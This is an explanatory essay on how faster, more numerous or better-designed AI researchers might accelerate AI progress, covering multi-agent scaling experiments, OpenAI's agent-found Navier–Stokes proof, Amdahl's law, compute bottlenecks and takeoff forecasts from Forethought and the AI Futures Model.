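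Size doesn't guarantee a better model either. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, with the same amount of computation as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.5% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 60% for Gopher, and needed less computation to run.

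Later training methods improved on this again. Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from 2025 trained with about the same amount of computation. The newer model does much better on the same test, which implies that the computation needed for a given score fell by a factor of two to five each year. Epoch thinks that better data explains much of the recent progress. One method is to train a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training computation. But part of that saving comes from not counting the computation used to train the teacher.

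### When a team has no more computation than one agent

An agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Several agents can share a task. The most careful comparison of such teams with a single agent is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). It covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The prompts and tools stayed the same throughout. Teams also got the same total amount of reasoning as single agents, so each team member had fewer rounds of thought than an agent working alone.

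The table shows how the average scores of four kinds of team compared with those of a single agent.

| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 81% higher | 57% higher |
| Searching the web | 9% higher | 35% lower |
| Ordinary office tasks | 6% higher | 11% lower |
| Work at a computer's command line | 2% higher | 19% lower |
| Fixing software bugs | 2% lower | 15% lower |
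| Planning in the game Minecraft | 39% lower | 70% lower |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read regulatory filings while another follows the news, and a coordinator can combine what they find. Minecraft tasks are harder to divide because each step depends on the one before. To make a wall out of the stone diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and finished in three turns. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the building to different agents, although only the building required real work, and used much of its budget on messages.

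This is fairly direct evidence that one mind with more time does serial work better than several minds with less. The worst team results exaggerate the difference, though, because they come from teams whose members never communicated and whose work was simply joined together by a program. The experiment also divided a fixed amount of thought, so it does not test what happens when a company gets more computing power and can run additional copies at full strength.

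Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent scored above about 45%. Better models may therefore gain less from working in teams. Their formula explains only about 37% of the variation in scores, so this is only a tendency, but the formula did identify the best structure for 87% of held-out test cases.

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a lead agent, running on Claude Opus 4, that sends several Claude Sonnet 4 agents to search the web. This team scored 90% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's own test. But such teams used about fifteen times as many tokens (words or parts of words) as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. In a separate test of web search, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. The team may therefore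 have done better largely because it could use more tokens.

Anthropic also reported that one ordinary model upgrade, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4, produced a larger gain in web search performance than giving the older model twice as many tokens to think with.

### From one agent to a thousand

*Agensh* (2026) reports the largest published test with a fixed model. Teams of different sizes had six hours to reproduce existing software, and automatic tests measured how much of it worked. Over five programs, going from one agent to 128 raised the average score by about 9.5 percentage points, to roughly 29%. On the document converter pandoc, a single agent passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents passed 51%, and 1,024 passed 55%. Each doubling of the pandoc team added an average of 2.4 points up to 128 agents and 1.4 points after that.

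The same runs allow a rough estimate of the parallel penalty λ. Teams of 8, 32 and 128 agents first exceeded a 30% pass rate at the checkpoints after 90, 60 and 30 minutes respectively. Sixteen times as many agents therefore reached the same point about three times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.4. With Forethought's value of 0.6, the speed-up would be about fivefold. The checkpoints are too far apart for a precise estimate, and 0.4 describes only one program and one way of organising a team, but forecasters have mostly lacked any measurements on AI copies.

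Other 2026 results also mostly show diminishing returns from adding agents. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in which scores on 24-hour tasks rose more and more slowly as teams grew from one agent to a hundred. In *Avalon-M1*'s own experiments, the amount of code grew more slowly than the number of agents, while the number of public messages grew faster. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight. This measures token use rather than quality, so a team that uses more tokens could still be worth having.

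For machine-learning research itself, *AIRA_2* (2026) offers a formula for the score *P* that *N* agents reach in time *t*:

$$P = 100\cdot\frac{g}{g+1}, \qquad g = \alpha\,\log(\gamma t+1)\,\log(\beta N+1)$$

Here α, β and γ are constants fitted to the results, unrelated to the exponents in the growth equation. More time and more agents both bring diminishing returns. Extra agents add little when they have almost no time to work, and also when they have so much time that the score is already near its maximum. In the formula, more time raises the value of an extra agent only while the score is below 50. The designers chose a formula with these properties in advance, so its shape is not a discovery. The formula also implies that enough agents could finish any task in a minute, which is impossible if some steps have to follow others. It may still be a good guide within the range of team sizes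 and times tested.

More agents did not always produce better research. *AutoScientists* (2026) reports that the largest team was never the best, and that on one task involving a coronavirus protein, the two smallest teams beat the standard team of nine. *AI-Supervisor* (2026) used between one and seven agents to look for gaps in existing research. Their best suggestion scored between 4.0 and 4.1 regardless of the number of agents, while the average suggestion improved from 2.97 with one agent to 3.39 with three, then fell slightly. The extra agents helped remove weak suggestions but did not produce a better top suggestion, as we might expect from copies with the same abilities.

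Organising agents differently can change these results even when the model stays the same. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents tried to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. Agents that shared what they had learned and had specialised roles produced programs that ran in 2–28% less time than those of agents that worked separately, and in 1–34% less time than those of agents that shared information but had no specialised roles. These ranges imply that sharing without roles was worse than not sharing in at least one case, perhaps because the agents all followed the same early lead. So λ depends partly on how a team is organised, and it could rise as people or AI systems learn to organise large teams.

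### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The most impressive result from a large team of agents came in September 2026, when OpenAI used about 10,000 of them to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. This was not a controlled experiment. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question, open for roughly 90 years, was whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof that it need not, because under a smooth outside force the fluid's speed can become infinite in a finite time.

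The agents found the proof in about 88 hours. They wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent one another 2.7 million messages. If 10,000 agents had worked the whole time, each would have written about 41 tokens a second and sent a message every twenty minutes. One agent at that pace would need a century to write 130 billion tokens.

A single agent might not have needed a century to find the proof. Many groups worked on the problem, some were trying to prove the opposite result, and much of the writing must have been duplicated or led nowhere. But the 88 hours do limit the serial depth of the work. Starting from what was already known, this model completed whatever chain of dependent steps the proof required in under four days. It did not need years of ideas maturing one after another, though before September 2026 someone could reasonably have argued that a problem this difficult required them,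 however fast the thinking.

It is much less clear how much the number of agents contributed. OpenAI's agents had also worked on an easier version of the problem, the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours, and their solution didn't need an outside force. That took around 5,000 hours of agent time, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. Since about a hundred agents were enough for this major result, perhaps a few hundred would have been enough for Navier–Stokes too. Or the Navier–Stokes proof may have depended on a rare idea that only a very large group was likely to find. According to *Avalon-M1*, nobody attempted the problem with a single agent.

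Other things changed during the effort:

- The model was new and, in OpenAI's description, significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI started the project partly because of its sudden improvement on mathematical tests.
- OpenAI was still training the model, and switched the agents to a better version partway through.
- After the Euler result, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to build on.
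- Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the best insights and pass them between groups. The group that found the proof had received this kind of help.

So the result came from many copies of a better mind, working quickly, with human guidance and a useful earlier result. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to give the same problem and the same hints to 1, 100 and 10,000 copies of both the new model and an older one. More copies could make up for a weaker model on this problem if 10,000 copies of the older model also succeeded, but not if they failed where 100 copies of the new one succeeded. The experiment would be expensive. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost of the solution in the millions of dollars. Willison (2026) calculates that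 the tokens used on all the problems OpenAI tried would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, including about $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes alone.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year, with extensive help from Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They had a breakthrough in mid-August, and by early September they had solved the Euler problem with an outside force. The two experts, using weaker models, took many months to reach a result comparable to the one OpenAI's system reached in days. The comparison is only partial, because OpenAI's effort differed in the number of agents as well as the quality of the model. OpenAI also began after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, an advantage that no forecast includes. It says that its staff and agents did not see the pair's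 work, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

### From set tasks to open-ended research

In nearly all of these experiments, someone had already chosen the problem and could recognise a solution, which favours running more copies. Even for the Navier–Stokes proof, translating it into a form a computer could check and then verifying it took only 17 hours. In much research, choosing the question is a large part of the work, and nobody can check the answer so easily.

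*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports on groups of agents that received only a topic, or a whole field, and instructions to make progress. Much of their output resembled the small advances that make up most of an ordinary scientist's work. The researchers conclude that AI can already automate a large part of ordinary theoretical research in areas like theirs, but they had not reviewed enough of the output to say how much was correct. Doubling the number of agents would have doubled the number of papers waiting for review. Agents may take over the reviewing too, but *AI-Supervisor* suggests that this would only partly solve the problem. When its agents kept only the findings they agreed on, 30% were correct, compared with 24% for the best single agent.

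Set tasks may also understate the value of adding more agents. A thousand agents working on one program soon get in one another's way, but across a whole field they could each work on a different problem. The λ of 0.4 from *Agensh* may therefore be too low for AI research as a whole, at least until separate, worthwhile projects run out. Set tasks can also understate the value of better minds, because scores cannot rise above 100% and the tasks rarely include anything that current models have no chance of solving.

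The results also go out of date quickly. Kim and colleagues used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now well behind the best, and found that the benefit of a team changes with the ability of its members. A forecast that applies λ estimated from today's agents to much better ones assumes that λ does not depend on ability. Trammell's proposed test, in which ever larger groups of agents work on NanoGPT for a fixed time, would be more informative if somebody repeated it with each new generation of model.

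## What faster researchers would still have to wait for

Proofs and programming tasks suit AI agents partly because a computer can check the results quickly. Researchers in many other fields have to build an instrument, wait for an experiment to finish or queue for a shared machine. Where waiting takes up much of their time, ten times as much thinking, whether from faster minds or more of them, will bring much less than ten times the progress. It is less clear that this limit applies to better-designed minds, which might need fewer experiments.

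### Telescopes and laboratories that close at night

Theoretical mathematics depends almost entirely on thought. The agents that found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for example, needed no measurements. Yudkowsky contrasts mathematics with particle physics, which has to wait for accelerators that are slow and expensive to build, and with the parts of astronomy that rely on space telescopes. He writes that if astronomers thought twice as fast and nothing else changed, they would just be more frustrated about telescope time.

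He thinks most fields are limited by thought, as mathematics is. Astronomers schedule every minute of a large telescope's time, but most laboratories shut down overnight so that people can sleep. If instruments were what limited these laboratories, somebody would be using them at night. This is a good argument that modest increases in speed would help. But a laboratory that works eight hours a day can use its instruments at most three times as much, so researchers who thought thirty times as fast would soon be waiting for the instruments.

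Instruments might then improve faster than they do now. Nobody has had much reason to build faster sensors and robots while human thinking limits the speed of research, and investment would move to them once they became the limit. However, building an instrument takes longer than rewriting an algorithm. Yudkowsky compares this delay to one in Fermi's reactor, where about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. The chain reaction could not sustain itself without them, so the reactor's output doubled every two minutes instead of every tenth of a second.

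A very capable AI might find a way round slow instruments. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that works out how proteins fold by thought alone, orders custom proteins from existing laboratories and uses them to build much faster tools. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting the shapes of single proteins. No such tools have followed, although Yudkowsky had in mind a far more capable AI using the predictions. AlphaFold also didn't rely on thought alone, since it learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring.

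He suggests imagining a fast AI as a whole civilisation in a box with a slow internet connection. While it waited, it would extract everything it could from the data it already had and plan the quickest route to faster tools. In a footnote, such an AI complains of waiting 20,000 years for its proteins, while only four days pass outside. That would require thinking almost two million times as fast as a person.

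### What Amdahl's law implies

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl showed how much a slow step limits a whole process. If a fraction *p* of the time goes on work that becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Suppose a team works in ten-day cycles, thinking and programming for six days and then waiting four days for an experiment. Researchers who work 30 times as fast finish their part in under five hours, but the cycle still takes 4.2 days. The team therefore goes only 2.4 times as fast, and would go only 2.5 times as fast if the researchers' work took no time at all.

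In *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 project, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) expect AI eventually to make AI software improve about 2,000 times as fast. The online essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that this is possible only if almost every part of the work gets faster, including cleaning data, designing tests and managing training runs. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, from the discussion that followed, gives an example with 200 activities, ten of which AI barely speeds up. If those ten make up 1% of the work, progress can be at most 100 times as fast.

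But an AI that is no better than a person at those ten activities might still do them 30 times as fast, which would raise the limit to 3,000. A commenter on the essay imagined a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all running a thousand times as fast, and expected mathematics to progress more than a thousand times as fast. Amdahl's law would not prevent this, because mathematicians rarely have to wait for anything. The essay's follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, acknowledges some misunderstandings of the forecast but still expresses doubt about very high speed-ups. For AI research, the argument then depends mostly on delays that thinking cannot shorten.

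A similar limit can apply to what research improves. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, as with the low-level programs that run on the chips. If those programs now achieve half of the best possible efficiency, their efficiency can only double. Further progress would then depend on parts that AI had done less to improve, such as the model's architecture, which researchers can test only with expensive experiments. AI progress might therefore come in spurts.

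### Replacing computing power with thought

AI researchers wait mainly for chips. By Yudkowsky's test, their field looks more like astronomy than a laboratory that closes at night. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe companies whose chips run one team's experiments while another team writes code, and the experiments often run overnight unattended. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took 10%.

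Chips can be busy all the time without being the only scarce input, since companies also pay enormous salaries to their best researchers. The effect of adding researchers depends on how well thought can replace computing power. Let *K* be the computing power available for experiments, *L* the amount of research labour and *Y* the pace of progress, all equal to 1 today. If thought and computing power have equal weights, a standard formula from economics gives

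$$Y=\left(\tfrac12 K^{\rho}+\tfrac12 L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma=\frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 1, ρ is 0 and the formula becomes *Y* = √(*KL*), the Cobb–Douglas form that Forethought's growth equation takes. In this case, progress can get faster without limit as labour grows. If σ is below 1, progress cannot exceed 2<sup>−1/ρ</sup> times today's pace unless computing power also grows.

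The table shows the pace of progress when labour grows and computing power does not.

| Elasticity σ | ρ | 10 times the labour | 900 times | A million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 30 | 1,000 | No ceiling |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4 |

A company with ten times as much labour would see little difference between these cases, so its experience would be a poor guide to what 900 times as much could do. The 900-fold column corresponds to Forethought's 30 copies working at 30 times the speed, if no effort is wasted. With the parallel penalty, those copies equal only about 230 times today's labour, and the three results fall to 15, 7.5 and 3.5.

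A bottleneck also weakens the feedback loop, because each further increase in labour does less. With ρ at −0.2 and labour at 230 times today's level, the weight of thinking, α, falls from 0.5 to about 0.25. That halves the returns to software research, *r*, from Forethought's 1.2 to 0.6. Progress would still be several times faster than it is now, but it would no longer be accelerating. Tadepalli's model, in which the loop accelerates in 49% of simulations, leaves out this kind of bottleneck.

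### What the elasticity might be

Researchers at Epoch AI pointed to a study of American manufacturing that found an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and capital. The same figure for AI research, with equal weights on labour and compute, would limit progress to about six times today's pace. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers this the best objection to an explosion driven by software alone. He reports that economists' estimates of the substitution parameter, ρ, range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies limits of about 2 to 100 times today's pace.

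He nevertheless expects AI research to have a higher ceiling than most of these. The ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold in typical studies, so applying their results to a 900-fold change is a huge extrapolation. Studies over longer periods find higher elasticities, perhaps because firms have time to reorganise, and fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. AI researchers can also test an idea on a small model first, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. If some routes to better AI, such as improving the software tools around a model, need little computing power, researchers can concentrate on those.

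Better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so experiments keep pace with researchers. Greater efficiency doesn't help if researchers mostly need experiments close in size to the largest models, because each of those takes up the same share of the chips as before. Davidson replies that the world's chips can run fewer such experiments than a decade ago, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithms kept improving.

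Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, and that such a bottleneck would make little difference until labour had grown about 100,000-fold. The table suggests an earlier effect, since at ρ = −0.2 progress is already only a third of the Cobb–Douglas pace after a 900-fold increase in labour. After allowing for compute bottlenecks, he puts the chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year at between 10% and 40%.

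Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI companies. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. The easier it is to replace researchers with computing power, the more strongly companies should have shifted towards chips. In symbols,

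$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma\,\ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

where *H* is the number of staff, *w* is their wage and *p* is the price of computing power. The companies shifted so strongly that the estimate of σ was 2.58, which implies no ceiling at all.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments of near-frontier size instead of raw computing power. These experiments have become more expensive as models have grown, yet companies have spent a rising share of their money on them. The new estimate of the elasticity was −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra thought achieves nothing without extra experiments.

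The second estimate depends heavily on the assumption that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Whitfill and Wu based this on a single report of how OpenAI divided its computing power in 2024. The assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments the same whatever the price, which probably pushes the estimate towards zero. The ratio also seems hard to reconcile with the estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing, although the two sources may define research differently.

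By September 2026 there was still no better measurement, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, still called the evidence inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and computing power each team gets, then compare the results. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips or both.

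### What researchers and companies report

Researchers' own expectations vary almost as widely. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gives the individual answers behind the fivefold average for the 30-by-30 workforce. The five interviewees, current or former researchers at leading AI companies, assumed that computing power would keep growing at its usual rate. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main limit. Their estimates suggested that overall progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast. One thought 30 years of progress would take ten years, and another thought 60 years' worth would take three.

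The researchers disagreed most about how far thought could reduce the need for computing power. One expected that running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible would speed up experimental work by 5%, while another expected it to make the work ten times as fast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland report an informal poll of six AI safety researchers. The median answer was that having a tenth of the computing power would make their research 40% slower, though answers ranged from no slowdown to 80%. Ten times as much computing power would make it only 18% faster. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula, the tenfold increase should speed research up by the same factor that the tenfold cut slows it down, which is about 1.7. The smaller gain is weak evidence of an elasticity below 1, but six answers are far too few to establish it.

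The poll can also be used to estimate how much research would gain from faster thinking. Researchers who think 30 times as fast have a thirtieth as much computing power for each day they experience. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow frontier researchers by 60%, rather than the poll's 40%, because safety research often needs fewer chips than work on leading models. They then estimate that a thirtyfold cut would leave 22% of normal progress per experienced day, which would make overall progress about seven times as fast. The same method applied to the poll's 40% would give about 14 times.

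By 2026 AI was doing enough of the work that companies could observe such limits directly, but they had published little about them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Workers reported smaller productivity gains, of about 4 times in the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey of technical workers. We would expect this gap if programming had sped up more than the rest of the job, although lines of code are a poor measure of useful output.

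OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. Agents and experiments compete for the same chips, so OpenAI evidently thought more AI labour was worth giving up some experiments. That would be a strange choice if only experiments limited its progress. OpenAI did not give the share itself, which would be more informative than its growth.

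Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate that the loop could sustain itself with no growth in computing power or human staff if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising. The 9% figure relies on gains that engineers report, so it may overstate the effect on research as a whole.

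### Getting more from each experiment

In the earlier example, faster thinking shortened one part of a ten-day research cycle, but better judgement could also reduce the number of cycles. Suppose a discovery normally takes 20 cycles, or 200 days. A team that thinks 30 times as fast needs 84 days. A team that works at ordinary speed but needs only five cycles, because it chooses better experiments, takes 50 days. A team with both advantages takes 21.

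In the substitution formula, learning *q* times as much from each experiment is equivalent to having *q* times as much computing power:

$$Y=\left(\tfrac12 (qK)^{\rho}+\tfrac12 L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The ceiling therefore rises *q*-fold as well. The next table starts with 900 times today's labour and compares a further 3.25-fold increase in labour with learning 3.25 times as much from each experiment.

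| ρ | 900 times the labour | With 3.25 times more labour | With 3.25 times more from each experiment | New ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 54 | 54 | None |
| −0.2 | 10 | 13 | 25 | 104 |
| −0.5 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 12 | 13 |

In the Cobb–Douglas case, better judgement and extra labour are equally useful, so a forecaster can count one as the other. This doesn't work when there is a bottleneck. When ρ is −0.5, no amount of extra labour can raise progress above four times today's pace, but better judgement can triple the pace.

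The figure of 3.25 comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey of eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best people rather than its median ones. The median answer was 6.25 times with the same computing power, and 3.25 times for research taste alone. If taste multiplies the pace of progress directly, instead of acting only like extra computing power, the result for ρ = −0.2 rises from 25 to 33. These were guesses by a small group, but companies' willingness to pay far more for their best researchers suggests that companies also see large differences between researchers.

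AlphaFold is evidence from outside AI research that a better design can learn more from the same data. Every group in the 2020 protein-structure prediction contest could use the same public collection of known structures, but AlphaFold's predictions were by far the most accurate. DeepMind also had more computing power than most of its rivals, so design may not explain the whole difference.

The researchers Forethought interviewed disagreed about how much better anyone could be at choosing experiments. One thought competent researchers already do it nearly as well as possible, and that random variation in the results limits how much anyone can improve. Another thought a few experiments are worth far more than all the others, so a better judge could gain a lot by running more of those.

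Speed and numbers can also improve experiments. A large, fast workforce could check every experiment for bugs, watch it as it ran and stop it once the answer was clear. This extra labour might raise the limit that experiments set on progress, at least until researchers had removed the obvious waste. In one breakdown, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that the quantity of AI thought would improve research taste by a factor of 2 to 8, and the quality of that thought by a factor of 1.5 to 5. The breakdown gave a total speed-up of 417-fold, which they thought was too high. They settled on 25-fold after two other methods gave 24 and 26.

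Nobody knows how much better than humans a mind could be at choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the best possible mind would be at least a thousand times better than the best humans. They reason partly from the wide differences among people, and admit that the estimate is highly speculative.

The amount of information in each result sets a firmer limit. If there are 1,000 equally likely explanations, as in the earlier guessing example, and each experiment answers one yes-or-no question, choosing experiments well cuts the number needed from about 500 to ten. No mind can reliably manage with fewer, so perfect judgement helps about as much as a fiftyfold increase in computing power. To do better, a researcher would need experiments that reveal more than a yes or no, or some prior reason to favour certain explanations.

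Some questions also need large experiments, however well researchers choose their experiments. One of Forethought's interviewees suggested that training on human feedback might not improve a model as small as GPT-2, although it works for GPT-3 and GPT-4. A more capable researcher might predict this from theory, but would probably still want a large training run to confirm it.

Good judgement depends partly on experience. A commenter on Davidson's essay argued that research taste goes out of date as a field advances, so AI researchers would have to keep seeing new experiments to stay good at choosing them. Davidson answered that AIs could learn from all of one another's results. If a field needs 1,000 experiments to advance one step, a human expert might see ten of them, while an AI could learn from all 1,000. The commenter replied that people also learn from their colleagues' experiments,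 probably quite efficiently within a single company, which would make the AIs' advantage smaller.

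## How much the choice changes a forecast

With Forethought's central values, a loop that turns every software gain into more copies finishes all its doublings in about 11 months. If the same gains make the existing copies think faster, the loop finishes in about ten weeks. Both runs illustrate the effect of this choice and aren't forecasts, because they put no limit on how good software can become.

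### The same loop with copies and with speed

Let *S* be the number of steps of thought that a company's chips can perform each second, relative to the start. Computing power for experiments stays fixed, and the exponents in the growth equation are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25. If the company spends every gain on copies, the pace of progress is proportional to *S*<sup>λα−β</sup>, as before, which is *S*<sup>0.05</sup>. If it spends every gain on speed, the parallel penalty no longer applies, and the pace is proportional to

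$$S^{\alpha-\beta} = S^{0.25}$$

The table also includes a company that splits each doubling evenly between copies and speed, raising each by about 41%. Times are in multiples of the first doubling, which takes about 11 days on Forethought's figures.

| | All gains buy copies | Even split | All gains buy speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling's length relative to the last | 0.966 | 0.901 | 0.841 |
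| Ten doublings finish after | 8.6 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| Twenty doublings finish after | 14.7 | 8.9 | 6.1 |
| Pace after twenty doublings | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| All doublings finish after | 29.4 | 10.1 | 6.3 |

The choice makes little difference at first. A thousandfold improvement takes about 95 days with copies and 57 with speed, and uncertainty in any one of the inputs could easily outweigh that gap. But after a millionfold improvement, the speed loop is running 16 times as fast as the copies loop. Splitting the gains evenly between the two gives a result much closer to the speed run than to the copies run, so a forecaster can get a much shorter forecast without assuming that all gains go into speed.

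The choice can also determine whether there is an explosion. With these exponents, *r* is 1.2 for copies and 2 for speed. If β were 0.4, each doubling would take 7% longer than the last with copies and 7% less time with speed. Progress slows with copies and accelerates with speed for any β between 0.3 and 0.5, which is a realistic range. Forethought's estimate of *r* for efficiency gains alone could be as low as 0.4 to 0.8 after allowing for fixed hardware. Copies would then never produce acceleration, but speed would if the estimate were above 0.6.

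Both runs ignore the time needed to train a new model. By the fortieth doubling, the copies run allows less than three days for each round and the speed run about 18 minutes. Forethought tested a version of its model in which the company uses some of its software gains to shorten training. Each time the pace of progress doubles, training must take half as long, which uses up one extra doubling of software. The same correction lengthens the copies run from 29 to 31 first-doubling times, and the speed run from 6.3 to 7.7. The correction still assumes that training can become as short as necessary. If training had a minimum length, the speed run would lose its advantage sooner.

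### Why design is not a third run

The table has no third column for better-designed minds because *S* counts steps of thought, and a better design changes how much each step achieves. Forethought's definition of software avoids this problem by measuring all improvements in equivalent copies. Forethought's values for β and the first doubling time depend on that unit, so a forecaster who changes the unit has to change them too.

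The choice of unit can halve the doubling time for the same software progress. Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. Forethought shortens this to six months to include improvements made after the main training run. It then shortens it to three by measuring progress in copies, because it counts each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of copies.

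Suppose we measure software by training efficiency instead. Each doubling is now worth two doublings of copies, so its contribution to the pace rises from λα = 0.3 to 0.6. The difficulty exponent also doubles, from 0.25 to 0.5, because each doubling now represents twice as much progress. Each doubling takes 2<sup>−0.1</sup>, or 0.933, times as long as the last, so together they take about 15 times as long as the first. The first takes about 22 days, so the total is again 11 months.

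A forecaster who raised the contribution to 0.6 and left β at 0.25 would get a total of only 4.6 first-doubling times. That low total would result from a mistake in the units, though it could be taken as proof that design beats even speed. The conversion from training to running costs is itself uncertain. Forethought estimates that a fourfold gain in training efficiency makes a model of a given ability between two and four times cheaper to run.

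The choice of unit affects the forecast only if the exchange rate between quality and copies changes as minds improve, in which case it matters a great deal. With these numbers, the loop accelerates only while a doubling of training efficiency is worth more than 1.67 doublings of copies. In the next table, the rate starts at Forethought's value of 2 and either falls steadily to 1, stays the same or rises steadily to 3 over twenty doublings of training efficiency. Times are in multiples of the time the first doubling takes.

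| Exchange rate | Ten doublings finish after | Twenty doublings finish after | Pace after twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 2 to 1 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 0.6 times |
| Stays at 2 | 7.5 | 11.2 | 4 times |
| Rises from 2 to 3 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 29 times |

If the exchange rate falls, progress stops accelerating after seven doublings and ends up slower than it was just after automation. If the rate rises, the acceleration itself keeps increasing. But the time needed for the first ten doublings differs by only about a fifth across the three cases. A company's AI systems could therefore become a thousand times more efficient to train without the company knowing which case it was in, unless it had measured the exchange rate directly.

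### What the main forecasts assume

Forethought estimates a roughly 60% chance that software improvements alone will compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and a roughly 20% chance that they will compress at least ten years into one. These years of progress are measured at the recent rate from software and hardware combined, so three of them require six years' worth of software progress. Forethought gives about a 40% chance that at least three years of progress will be compressed into four months, and about a 10% chance for at least ten.

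In the copies run above, ten years of progress would take about ten months. Forethought's probability is much lower partly because its simulations include a limit on software, somewhere between a millionfold and 10<sup>16</sup>-fold beyond the first fully automated researchers, and returns get worse as software approaches that limit. The simulations also vary the initial speed-up and *r*, and in many of them progress slows from the start. For forecasts of this much progress, the distance to the limit may matter as much as the choice between speed and copies.

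The AI Futures Model, which represents research taste separately, puts more weight on quality. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes equivalent workers as a "much less natural unit" than taste and predicts that taste would drive most of any explosion. In 38% of simulations, improvements in taste alone, with no extra coding or computing power, made each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. With median values, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before, although growth in computing power and better coding could still keep progress fast.

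In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) revised the model in August. They added the time needed to train each new system, which made very fast takeoffs less likely, and two of them adopted more optimistic values for taste after seeing early results from a new evaluation. Their median dates for AI that could replace a company's human programmers ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

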